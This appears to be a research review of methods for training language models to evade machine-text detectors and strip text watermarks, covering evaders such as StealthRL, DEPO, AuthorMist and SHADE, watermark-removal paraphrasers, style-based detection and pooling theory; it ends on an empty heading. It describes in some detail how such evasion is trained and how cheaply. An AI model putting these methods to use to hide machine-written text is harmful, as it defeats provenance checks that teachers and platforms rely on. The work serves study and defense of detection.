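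Most of the commercial services in the study charged less than $150 for 10,000 queries. The study estimates that the whole process, including a few hours of training on consumer hardware, costs a few hundred dollars. However, the result comes from RoBERTa-large, which is free to run. The experiments on commercial services used up to 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 queries. The study doesn't establish how well 10,000 queries would work against Originality.

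Nicks and colleagues infer that it may be extremely difficult or impossible to stop an attacker from collecting enough scores. A query limit low enough to prevent this would also affect honest customers. The experiment's 10,000 passages of 120 tokens come to roughly 900,000 words, and an agency that checks its writers' work might submit that much. The pattern of queries could be a better sign of an attack than the amount, since the queries in this experiment were two different continuations of each of 5,000 openings.

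Attackers may also be able to share the cost of an attack. In another test, the researchers trained the chat version of Llama 2 on ChatGPT's answers to general instructions, using RoBERTa-large to pick the more human-like answer in each pair. When the trained model wrote essays of about 250 tokens, the detector's AUROC was 0.43, compared with 0.83 for the original chat model, even though the training data contained no essays collected for the purpose and no text written by Llama 2. Training on Llama 2's own essays lowered the AUROC further, to 0.26. Perplexity rose from 6.0 to 7.0 in both cases.

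One labeled dataset can be used for several models and kinds of writing. The researchers said they would publish their own datasets, including pairs scored by the commercial services. Anyone who trains on such data sends the detector no queries, so the owner can't spot the training or stop it by limiting queries. The data would become less useful if the owner changed the detector enough to reverse many of the old rankings.

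### Creative writing at a 1% false-positive rate

The test closest to a classroom used short stories. Some guidance for teachers recommends creative assignments to limit AI use, and Nicks and colleagues wanted to see whether detectors would still work on creative writing. They chose Originality, the strongest commercial detector in their earlier tests, and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that performed well for its size. The prompts and human-written stories came from a Reddit forum for writing exercises.

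The first round used stories from GPT-4 because the researchers wanted texts with a wide range of Originality scores. Training took two hours. Zephyr could then write useful training pairs itself, so for the second round the researchers had it write new stories, scored them with Originality and trained again.

| Model | AUROC | Stories caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 0.94 | 89% |
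| After one round | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

The AUROC of 0.85 after the first round greatly understates the damage, since the miss rate at the strict threshold rose from 11% to 68%. The second round lowered the AUROC more than the first but changed the number of stories caught much less. This is the only experiment in the study that reports detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so the practical damage in the others could be larger or smaller than their AUROCs suggest.

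According to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Turnitin's detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed.

Evasion also makes the remaining flags less reliable. Suppose a tenth of those 75,000 papers were machine-written and the detection rates for stories applied to them. The 67,500 honest papers would produce 675 false flags. If every cheating student used the original Zephyr, their papers would produce 6,675 correct flags, so about one accused student in 11 would be innocent. If they all used the model from the second round instead, their papers would produce only 1,725 correct flags, and more than one accused student in four would be innocent.

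### The case against relying on detectors

Nicks and colleagues advise against continued use of machine-text detectors and urge schools to revise how they assess students. They go further and argue that robust detection may be unsolvable in practice, because anyone can repeat the training against each new detector. They considered three defenses without testing them:

- Model developers could restrict fine-tuning, but this is outside the control of whoever sells the detector.
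- Vendors could admit only trusted users, such as teachers with a school account, at the cost of shutting out legitimate customers.
- Detectors could return only a yes or no, but a teacher would then not know how confident the detector was.

The experiments support the practical advice better than the general argument that defenders must lose. A school can't assume that a detector with publicly available scores will catch someone willing to spend a few hundred dollars training a model to evade it, or someone who downloads that model. But the researchers didn't retrain any detector on an evader's output and measure how much it cost to evade again, which one would need to know to judge the general argument.

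The texts were also short. Most were about 120 tokens long and the longest were between 250 and 500, well below the length of a typical term paper. Detectors usually do better with more text, and when the researchers doubled the length, RoBERTa-large's AUROC on the original model rose from 0.84 to 0.92. On the trained model it rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. This suggests that the trained model can still evade detection at 250 tokens, but doesn't show whether it could at 2,500.

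Most of the detailed experiments targeted RoBERTa-large, which was already old at the time. OpenAI had built it to recognize text by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, and measured about 95% accuracy on 510-token samples, which it considered too low for using the detector on its own. The commercial detectors were the versions on sale in 2023, and vendors may have replaced them since.

The language models were also small, and it isn't clear whether a larger model would help or hinder the attacker. In the one comparison, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters evaded RoBERTa-large about as well as the 7-billion version (an AUROC of 0.26 against 0.28), and GPT-4 preferred the larger model's text in 72.8% of 1,000 comparisons. If this pattern holds, better models would write better evasive text but evade detection about as easily.

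Detectors of a different design may be harder to beat. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated the DPO attack on newer open models and found that their text could still be detected by its writing style. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, reported that their company's detector still caught 93.2% of text from a rewriting model tuned to evade it.

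## Later text evaders and the detectors that withstood them

Nicks and colleagues had found direct reinforcement learning against a detector much less effective than DPO. By 2026, four groups had made direct reinforcement learning work on open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, about half the size of the Llama 2 model in the earlier experiment. All four used GRPO or a close variant. *AuthorMist* describes six rewriting models, each trained against a different detector. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained one rewriter against two detectors at once. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, built DEPO, a rewriter that has to stay close to the original meaning. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, entered SHADE in a competition to write text that unseen detectors would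 miss. SHADE writes from a prompt, while the other three groups' models rewrite text that a language model has already produced.

| Evader | Model | Training detectors | Their miss rate after training | Results on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorMist | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | One of six for each model | 92% to 100% | Miss rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the pair |
| StealthRL | Qwen 3, 4 billion | RoBERTa-large and Fast-DetectGPT | 99.8% for both | Binoculars missed 99.8%, MAGE 91.1% |
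| DEPO | Qwen 3, 4 billion | MAGE | 73% | Binoculars missed 92%, Fast-DetectGPT 91%, RoBERTa-large 58%, RADAR 36% |
| SHADE | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | A smaller copy of a leading 2025 detector | 98.5%, with up to ten tries | Sixth and seventh place in the competition |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to language models. MAGE and RADAR are classifiers trained on labeled examples, and RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphraser that was learning to evade it.

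The miss rates come from different tests and thresholds. Ranganath and Ramesh set every detector to a 1% false-positive rate, while the DEPO figures use standard thresholds. When set to that same 1% rate, MAGE missed 95.7% of DEPO's rewrites, compared with 7.8% of the original AI texts.

### Where the evasion carried over

In the *AuthorMist* experiments, the commercial detectors GPTZero, Sapling and Originality initially missed 4%, 2% and 0% of 300 AI-paraphrased news summaries. Against models trained to evade each one, they missed 92%, 98% and 94%. The model trained against Originality also evaded the other five detectors, with an average miss rate of 95% across all six.

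Training against OpenAI's free RoBERTa detector gave the opposite result. Originality still caught every text from that model, and GPTZero missed only 2%. OpenAI's detector had missed all the AI summaries before training, so its scores may have given the model little to learn from. Nicks and colleagues found that training against the free RoBERTa-large detector also weakened Originality, but here Originality's AUROC stayed at 1.00. Originality may have changed its detector between the two studies, or the difference may come from the test material.

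The AuthorMist figures also reflect a form of best-of-n sampling. For each passage, the system writes eight versions and keeps the one with the lowest average detector score, so it needs access to a detector every time someone uses it. The abstract gives success rates of 78.6% to 96.2%, which don't match the study's table. When Ranganath and Ramesh gave the Originality-trained model a single attempt, four free detectors caught 20.3% of its text on average at a 1% false-positive rate. They caught 45.0% of the untouched AI text and 28.4% of the text paraphrased by a model not trained on detector scores. Without selection, the trained model was therefore only modestly better than an untrained paraphraser at evading detectors it wasn't trained against.

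StealthRL reduced the average detection rate to 2.4% without choosing among several rewrites. Ranganath and Ramesh tested it on 14,656 AI texts, rewriting each text once without querying a detector. The detection rate for MAGE, a detector they had kept out of training, fell from 84.3% to 8.9%, although its AUROC only dropped from 0.98 to 0.89.

The AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.71 to 0.055, meaning that it rated the rewritten text as more human than real human text about 94% of the time. Its scores now separated the two kinds of text better than before, but in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues measure how far a detector's AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction, because a detector with an AUROC near zero can still separate the texts. An operator could use this separation by adding a second threshold that flags implausibly human scores. This would probably catch StealthRL in its current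 form, though an attacker who knew about the threshold could train for scores in the middle of the human range.

RADAR was the hardest to fool of the detectors that Wang and colleagues kept out of training. It missed 28% of the original AI texts but only 1% of StealthRL's rewrites, so rewriting made the texts easier for it to catch. DEPO, trained against MAGE, raised RADAR's miss rate only to 36%. But RADAR was not especially hard to beat when targeted directly. When Wang and colleagues trained a new version of DEPO against it, using a different collection of texts, RADAR's miss rate rose from 44% to 95%.

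The same change of target made DEPO much weaker against MAGE. On that second collection, MAGE missed 86% of the text from the version trained against it and 19% from the version trained against RADAR. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector affects the attack more than the choice of training texts. Operators can therefore gain some protection by not revealing which detector they use, unless the attacker happens to pick one that works similarly.

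The competition tested this more realistically, because the entrants couldn't query the detectors that would judge them. Tommasel and Rodriguez rebuilt one of the best detectors from the previous year's contest, using a smaller language model so that it would fit on their hardware. The copy scored 99% on its validation data, and SHADE evaded it almost completely. Yet the two versions of SHADE finished only sixth and seventh against the unseen detectors, in the middle of the field. Tommasel and Rodriguez attribute this to patterns that exploited their copy specifically.

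### What the evaders lost in meaning and style

StealthRL evaded detectors but badly damaged the text. A language model acting as judge rated the quality of its rewrites at 2.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for ordinary paraphrases, and their similarity in meaning to the originals at 2.64, compared with 4.06. Another model estimated the probability that the original and the rewrite imply each other, which averaged 0.32 for StealthRL and 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases.

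The damage to quality may be avoidable. In a smaller trial with the same reward, the judge rated StealthRL's text 4.10 out of 5, while three detectors caught an average of only 5.0% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. Ranganath and Ramesh warn that their small trials aren't directly comparable with the main test, but they don't explain why the quality differed so much.

StealthRL adds a reward for evasion to a small reward for similarity, with fixed weights, so a large gain in evasion can outweigh a loss of meaning. To preserve meaning, DEPO sets a minimum for average similarity and adjusts the weight on similarity during training. The weight rises when the average is below the minimum. When the average is above it, the weight falls and training can focus on evasion.

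Wang and colleagues measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word in context and gives 1 for identical texts. They preferred it to a measure that compares sentences as a whole because it is more sensitive to small changes that reverse the meaning. Swapping the names in a sentence about Alicia giving Marcus a camera lowered BERTScore by 8.3% but the whole-sentence measure by only 0.3%.

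With the similarity floor set at 0.85, DEPO's rewrites averaged 0.857. A language model judged them nearly equivalent to the originals, scoring them 4.94 out of 5, and gave StealthRL's rewrites 2.94. Training on evasion alone raised MAGE's miss rate from 73% to 90% but lowered the average similarity to 0.80.

DEPO's success at evading MAGE depended heavily on the floor. The rewrites' average MAGE score, where 1 means certainly human-written, was 0.87 with a floor of 0.80, 0.71 with a floor of 0.85, and 0.02 with a floor of 0.90. DEPO therefore seems to need a minimum amount of rewording to evade MAGE. This gives defenders little protection in practice, since ordinary paraphrasing scores about 0.85 for similarity to the original and few attackers would need to stay closer than that.

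SHADE's reward was based only on the surrogate's score, not on meaning or quality, with a KL penalty to restrain the model. Its best version wrote 374 words on average, compared with the original model's 551. The vocabulary became less varied, the text became easier to read, and the share of repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. Tommasel and Rodriguez note that successful evasion doesn't make writing more human-like. SHADE learned in part to write less and more plainly, which might be acceptable in a product review but not in a long essay.

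SHADE's headline result also depended on repeated attempts. For each of 66 prompts, it could write up to ten texts and keep one that the surrogate missed. The surrogate missed 98.5% of SHADE's texts under this procedure, and 59.1% when SHADE had a single attempt per prompt.

### Whether low-cost adapter training is enough

Training every weight of a model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains only small sets of additional ones, called adapters. If adapters are enough to build an evader, more people can afford to build one.

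Of the four projects, only SHADE compared the two approaches directly. The table gives the surrogate's miss rate on the 66 prompts, with up to ten attempts per prompt. The original model's miss rate was 1.5%.

| KL penalty | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported, because the text collapsed into repeated tokens | 80.3% |
| Weaker | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| Stronger | 80.3% | 0% |

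Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that adapters can't change a model enough to evade the detector while keeping it close to the reference model. StealthRL and DEPO are evidence against this as a general rule. Both used LoRA adapters, with KL penalties of about the same nominal strength as SHADE's weaker penalty, and both evaded the detectors they were trained against.

SHADE may have failed because it had a harder starting point. Its surrogate missed almost none of the original model's text, whereas StealthRL's two training detectors already missed 61% and 80% at a 1% false-positive rate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MAGE missed less than 1% of the original texts at its standard threshold, and DEPO still learned to evade it. Learning to rewrite an existing text may also be easier than learning to write a new one that evades detection. The projects used different models,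 detectors and training schedules, so their results can't establish why SHADE failed. The two successes matter more to a defender than SHADE's failure, and it would be unwise to rely on the cost of full training as a barrier.

### How much the detector's score adds

All these evaders learned from a detector, but some of their success might have come from rewriting alone. Zheng (2026) tested this in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* with DIAL, a system that rewrites Chinese text. DIAL adds random noise to a numerical representation of a passage, then reconstructs the passage in a more human style. More noise produces a stronger rewrite. DIAL learned from 436,000 pairs of human texts and AI versions of them, with the detector's score as an additional reward. For the test, Zheng removed that reward from training.

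| Rewriting strength | Detector reward | Detector's miss rate | Similarity to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Yes | 79.7% | 0.935 | 21.1 |
| Medium | No | 89.4% | 0.928 | 26.4 |
| Strong | Yes | 94.6% | 0.928 | 21.2 |
| Strong | No | 92.4% | 0.921 | 26.1 |

At the strong setting, the reward added only about two percentage points of evasion, and at the medium setting DIAL evaded the detector more often without the reward. Zheng concludes that the reward mainly improved the text. With it, perplexity was closer to the 16.5 measured for human writing, and the rewrites stayed slightly closer to the originals.

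This comparison has two limitations. The "no reward" version was still influenced by the detector, because Zheng had used the detector to select the training pairs, keeping only human texts rated clearly human and AI texts rated clearly artificial. The full model also trained for 100,000 steps and the reduced versions for only 60,000, so longer training may explain some of the improvement in quality.

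In a small comparison by Ranganath and Ramesh, the two training detectors gave the rewrites an average probability of 0.36 of being AI-generated when the reward was for preserving meaning but not for evasion. The average was 0.33 with a reward for evasion alone and 0.23 with the combination they finally chose. Including the detector's score in the reward therefore helped, but much of the evasion occurred without it.

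The results in *AuthorMist* vary more by detector. The researchers trained a second version on the same texts by ordinary imitation, without detector feedback. GPTZero missed 82% of its output, compared with 84% for the model trained against Originality. Training on Originality's scores helped mainly against Originality itself, which missed 94% of that model's output but only 18% of the imitation-trained version's.

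Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, trained models to evade detectors without using a detector in the training. They used DPO on about 7,000 pairs to make Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) prefer human-written text over the model's own text on the same topic. On Llama's news articles, Binoculars went from nearly perfect classification to labeling practically everything human. RADAR's detection rate fell less, from 93% to 62% at a 1% false-positive rate. Choosing pairs that differed most in certain features of grammar and style lowered it further, to 32%.

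A RoBERTa classifier that Pedrotti and colleagues trained on Llama's news articles dropped from perfect results to about chance. Another, trained on scientific abstracts, remained almost perfect. An attacker using this method doesn't query the detector, so its owner can't prevent the attack by limiting or hiding scores. Training a detector for one kind of document sometimes helps considerably.

Wang and colleagues tested DEPO against a similar specialist detector, which they had trained on peer reviews from 2017 to 2019 for a machine-learning conference. On reviews from 2020 to 2022, the detector missed 3% of the AI reviews at its standard threshold before DEPO rewrote them and 41% afterward. But its AUROC was still about 0.99, so it still ranked nearly all the rewritten reviews as more suspicious than the human ones. A lower threshold, set using human reviews, would probably have caught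 many of the reviews it missed. However, DEPO had no access to the detector during training, and nobody has reported results for a version that did.

### Detecting a model by its style

Rivera Soto and colleagues presented the strongest reply to the DPO attack at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a network trained to recognize authors. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author get similar lists even when their topics differ. StyleDetect then checks how close a new text's list is to those of known machine-written samples.

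They trained three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against Fast-DetectGPT, using DPO, and had them write Reddit comments.

| Detector | AUROC before training | After training against Fast-DetectGPT | After training against StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| SemDetect | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

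Unlike the first two detectors, StyleDetect had the advantage of 100 samples from each model before its evasion training. In real use, an operator often doesn't know which model wrote a text. To check how much the samples mattered, Rivera Soto and colleagues included SemDetect, which used the same samples but compared texts by meaning instead of style. SemDetect did far worse, so the samples alone don't explain StyleDetect's result. In a further test, StyleDetect still worked well with samples from a different model, though it lost some accuracy on all three models tested.

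They attribute this to the lack of a single human style. DPO against a detector teaches a model to avoid certain signs of machine writing, but not to write like any particular person. Even training directly against StyleDetect didn't help the attacker. But this was only one training setup, and if both texts in a pair were obviously in the model's style, picking the slightly less obvious one may have taught the model very little.

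Rivera Soto and colleagues then built an evader to beat StyleDetect. It is a 7-billion-parameter rewriter that receives 16 texts by a human author and imitates that author's style. They first trained it to turn paraphrased Reddit comments back into the human originals. Then they trained a detector to recognize its output and used DPO to make that output less recognizable. The finished system rewrites each text three times and takes about ten times as long per text as the DPO model.

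This evader brought all nine detectors in the study, including StyleDetect, close to chance on single Reddit comments. It transferred well to Amazon reviews but less well to blog posts. The table gives results for blog posts by three newer models, measured by AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 1%. Each figure is for the best-performing detector, with its scores averaged over several posts.

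| Posts pooled | Unmodified AI text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reddit comments were harder to detect, with a score of only 0.68 after pooling ten, though the simpler DPO evader became detectable there with five. An attacker can also make pooling less effective by rewriting text paragraph by paragraph. When the researchers rewrote essays this way, the best detector reached only 0.74 after pooling five pieces of text, whereas it separated essays rewritten as a whole perfectly after three.

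### Why pooling documents helps

The usual theoretical argument against text detection comes from Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), who proved in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can exceed this limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine writing. It is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

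The texts a detector flags are also such a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If the false-positive rate is x, the detection rate is at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. AUROC is the average detection rate over all values of x from 0 to 1, so averaging this upper limit gives the formula. With a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, or catch more than 21% of machine text at a 1% false-positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as models get better at imitating people, TV shrinks and detection must become less reliable.

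Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) answer in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to one sample at a time. As long as the two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples make them distinguishable. Suppose that the only difference is a habit of phrasing that appears in 60% of a model's documents and 40% of people's. The TV for one document is 0.2. A detector that counts how many documents from the same source show the habit can do much better:

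| Documents pooled | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

If a detector has 25 documents from each source and flags a source when at least 17 show the habit, it catches 27% of machine sources, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. With 100 documents and a threshold of 52, it catches 96%, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The number of documents needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if an evader halves TV, the detector needs about four times as many.

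Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that many operators already have several documents from each person. Schools keep students' earlier essays, conference organizers receive several reviews from the same reviewer, and online platforms store users' posts. But pooling works best when the same machine wrote all the documents. If a student uses a model for only one essay in five, the habit in the example appears in 44% of that student's essays instead of 60%. The difference from the human rate is a fifth as large, so the detector needs about 25 times as many essays.

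Pooling can also wrongly flag honest writers, because it averages out random errors but not consistent ones. A student who naturally uses the suspicious phrasing in 60% of essays would look more and more like a machine as more essays were pooled. The experiment probably understates this risk, because its 12,000 human Reddit comments came from 12,000 different people. Pooling them mixes many styles, whereas a school would pool the work of one student. Before relying on the method, a school would need to test it on sets of essays, each written by a single honest writer.

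### Audits and academic use

Most of these experiments used free detectors, some of them several years old. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality and GPTZero) and an open RoBERTa-based one on texts of various lengths and genres. Pangram had almost no false positives or false negatives, and it remained accurate on AI text rewritten by a "humanizer", a commercial tool for getting past detectors. It was also the only one of the four that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without catching less AI text.

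The audit is valuable because most of the other favorable evidence for Pangram comes from the company itself. Its staff wrote *DAMAGE*, in which the detector largely withstood a rewriter tuned to evade it. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that every text detector fails on rewritten text. But the audit used a ready-made humanizer and didn't test an evader trained on Pangram's own scores, the kind of attack that raised Originality's miss rate from 0% to 94% in the AuthorMist experiments.

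Zheng's study is much more critical of how universities use detectors. Some Chinese universities screen theses with commercial detectors, and students can face serious penalties if the reported share of AI text exceeds a limit such as 20%. According to Zheng, some companies that sell these checks also sell rewriting services to lower the scores.

To test how meaningful such percentages are, Zheng built a procedure that splits a long document into passages, scores each one, and uses DIAL to rewrite the most suspicious ones until the overall score reaches a chosen target. The 50 test documents initially averaged 98.7%. With a target of 30%, they averaged 30.5% after DIAL rewrote about two-thirds of the text. With a target of 10%, they averaged 10.1%, but DIAL had to rewrite 89% of the text. The procedure took two to five minutes per document on one GPU.

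Zheng tested a research detector with unlimited access to its scores, so the result concerns a different weakness from the audit of Pangram and doesn't contradict it. If a university sets a fixed percentage limit, even an accurate detector offers limited protection when students can check drafts with the same detector and keep rewriting until they are below the limit. The university could make this harder by hiding the scores from students before they submit, but a student accused of cheating would still need to see the evidence.

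## Paraphrasers trained to remove watermarks

A text watermark is a pattern that a model's provider adds on purpose, whereas the detectors described so far look for patterns that occur in model output anyway. A secret key biases the model's choice of words, and a statistical test using the same key later detects the bias. The provider can keep both the key and the detector private, so an attacker may never see a detection score or even learn whether a text was flagged. Researchers have still trained paraphrasers that remove watermarks under these conditions.

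### Counting green tokens

In the most widely studied design, the software combines the key with the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary at random, often into equal halves. It makes the tokens in one half, the "green list", somewhat more likely. The split changes from one position to the next, so readers notice nothing. Someone writing without the key picks green tokens about half the time by luck. The detector recreates each split and counts the green tokens. For G green tokens out of N, it computes

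z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Detectors often flag a text when its z-score is above 4, which should happen for only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts.

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) includes a watermarked essay on *Don Quixote* written by Llama 2, along with paraphrases of it.

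| Version of the essay | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked original | 504 | 252 | 463 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 502 | 251 | 301 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrase by a trained evader | 441 | 220.5 | 201 | −1.9 |

The ordinary paraphrase is still above the threshold because it keeps many of the original phrases, along with their green tokens. The evader's version has fewer green tokens than would be expected by chance.

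SynthID, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, by contrast leaves the model's probabilities largely unchanged (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *MarkSec*). A function that depends on the key gives each candidate token a score, and a series of pairwise contests decides which token the model writes. The detector checks whether the text fits those scores better than it would by chance.

### Practicing on a homemade watermark

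In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Diaa and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the published watermarking algorithm but had no key, no access to the provider's detector and no watermarked text from the provider.

The attacker could still run the algorithm on an open model with their own key, which also provides a working detector for that model's text. The researchers generated watermarked answers to 1,000 prompts this way, drawing a new random key each time. The paraphraser therefore had to learn changes that work against any key rather than memorize one key's green lists.

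An untrained paraphraser then rewrote each answer 16 times. A rewrite counted as a success if the homemade detector missed it and its quality was high enough. This best-of-n sampling usually produced at least one success, even when most attempts failed. The researchers paired successes with failures and used DPO to train the paraphraser to favor rewrites like the successes.

An attacker who held the provider's key could skip the training and sample several rewrites of each text instead. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested this by letting the attacker score eight rewrites and keep the least suspicious one, and detection fell to 3% for one watermark and 0% for another. Diaa and colleagues' attacker can't check rewrites against the provider's key, so the first one has to evade detection, which DPO makes likely.

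Collecting about 7,000 preference samples took under 5 GPU hours, and training a 7-billion-parameter paraphraser took about 2 more. The total cost was under $10, versus a few hundred dollars for the attack by Nicks and colleagues, who had to pay for queries to commercial detectors. The paraphrasers had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only LoRA adapters, which is further evidence that an evader doesn't need to train all of a model's weights.

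### Evasion and transfer

The main tests covered four watermarks. Dist-Shift uses a green list, while Exp, Inverse and Binary use the key to steer random sampling. At a 1% false-positive rate, the provider's detector missed at least 96.6% of the text from paraphrasers trained on the watermark being tested, and at least 94.3% from paraphrasers trained on a different one.

Those results are for text generated by Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The researchers also tested Exp on text generated by Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and this second test shows how much the training added.

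| Method of rewriting | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Contractions, swapped words or synonyms | Under 20% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), untrained | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), trained on Binary | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), trained on Inverse | 97.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), trained on Exp | 97.3% |

Training on another watermark raised the miss rate for the same Llama model by 29 to 36 percentage points. A provider would gain little by keeping its algorithm secret, because training on a different, published watermark works nearly as well as training on the provider's own.

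In an appendix, Diaa and colleagues tested two 3-billion-parameter paraphrasers, trained on Exp and on a watermark called Unigram, against SynthID and other newer watermarks. On texts of up to 256 tokens, the paraphrasers achieved the best combinations of evasion and quality against SynthID, beating GPT-4o, a far larger model. Neither paraphraser was trained on SynthID, so training on it might have worked even better.

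The researchers suggest that the evasion transfers across watermarks because they all act on individual tokens. Phrases copied from the original carry the signal, and the trained paraphraser's output shared fewer word sequences with the original than output from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or the paraphraser's own untrained version. The paraphraser also doesn't need the watermark key, because the new words it chooses are green only as often as they would be by chance.

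When the provider loosened the detection threshold to accept a 10% false-positive rate, the miss rate fell to 80% for Dist-Shift and 77% for Exp. The detector therefore caught 20% and 23% of the rewritten texts, but it would also flag 10% of texts with no watermark. Some of the watermark survives the rewriting, but far too little to justify accusing anyone.

The claim that the text keeps its quality is weaker. The main judge, a language model, graded each paraphrase against the original prompt rather than the source text, so it could easily miss omissions. For instance, the evader's *Don Quixote* essay leaves out the windmills, which the ordinary paraphrase keeps.

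### What longer texts restore

Watermark designers often answer such attacks by pointing to longer texts, which do make some paraphrases easier to detect. Hwang, Park and Ok (2025), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, calculate that a threshold of z = 4 corresponds to about 63% green tokens in a text of 230 tokens. The same formula gives 59% at 500 tokens and 55% at 1,500. The ordinary paraphrase of the *Don Quixote* essay is 60% green, so a detector would miss a short text with that percentage but catch a long one. The trained evader's version is 46% green, which would pass at any length.

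Experiments also show that watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. *BiMark* (2025) reports that after light paraphrasing, a detector caught 55% of SynthID texts with 50 tokens and 98% of those with 200. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLCracker*, tested whether trained paraphrasers could remove the advantage of length. They trained the paraphrasers with a variant of GRPO, using no detector, only 100 watermarked answers and the prompts that produced them. The reward favored rewrites that kept the meaning of the watermarked answer but changed its wording. Training a 4-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

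They counted a rewrite as successful only if the detector missed it and a similarity model rated it close to the original, which partly answers the objection about missing content. These are average success rates across six watermarks:

| Text length | 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, untrained | GPT-4o, untrained | The same Qwen model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| 1,500 tokens | 35% | 33% | 77% |

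Training added 15 percentage points on the shorter texts and 42 on the longer ones. Longer text therefore protects a watermark well against casual paraphrasing, but much less against a paraphraser trained to remove it.

The study's headline success rate of 98.5% on 1,500-token texts was against the Unigram watermark. Against the other five watermarks, the same model succeeded on 67% to 78% of long texts. Unigram uses one fixed green list, so 100 samples may have been enough for the model to learn which words to avoid.

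SynthID did poorly on long texts even against an untrained paraphraser. GPT-4o, simply instructed to rewrite, succeeded on 88% of 1,500-token texts. SynthID did much better in *BiMark* because the paraphrasing was milder, so a claim that a watermark survives paraphrasing is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the paraphrasing was.

### Evasion without training

Methods that need no training can also reach such rates. BIRA, by Hwang and colleagues, uses an ordinary language model but makes it less likely to reuse the original's more surprising words, where a watermark can most affect word choice. Across seven watermarks, GPT-4o-mini evaded detection 49.6% of the time with plain paraphrasing and 99.5% with BIRA. BIRA also evaded detection more often than the paraphrasers of Diaa and colleagues, but was slightly less faithful to the original. In *The Mark Fades*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues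 report over 90% success with an evolutionary search.

When Li and colleagues counted only rewrites that both removed the watermark and passed a quality check, plain rewriting by a language model beat a specialized attack that had removed more watermarks. Preference training is therefore one of several cheap ways to remove watermarks, and a provider that managed to block it would still face the others.

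### Why a query limit doesn't help

Limiting queries can slow an attacker who needs the detector's verdicts for training. Outsiders can't build an exact copy of a commercial text detector such as Originality from a description, because they don't have the data it was trained on. But a watermark detector is usually a short published formula plus a key, so an attacker can reproduce everything except the key, and training over many random keys removes the need for the real one.

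The provider also gets little or no warning of these attacks. An earlier attack, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, cost under $50 but required querying the watermarked model to work out the watermark's rules, and the provider could look for those queries. Huang and colleagues' attack needs 100 watermarked answers, no more than an ordinary customer might request in a week. Diaa and colleagues' attack needs none, so an attacker could finish training before the provider switches the watermark on.

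*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) compares attackers with and without access to a public detector. Access helped attackers who wanted to change only a few words, but rephrasing without access worked better for those willing to change more. The study also tested combining the public detector with a private one to catch texts edited until they barely pass. This caught many careless attackers, but those who kept editing beyond the public threshold often escaped. Keeping a detector private therefore mainly protects against light edits.

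### What newer designs defend against

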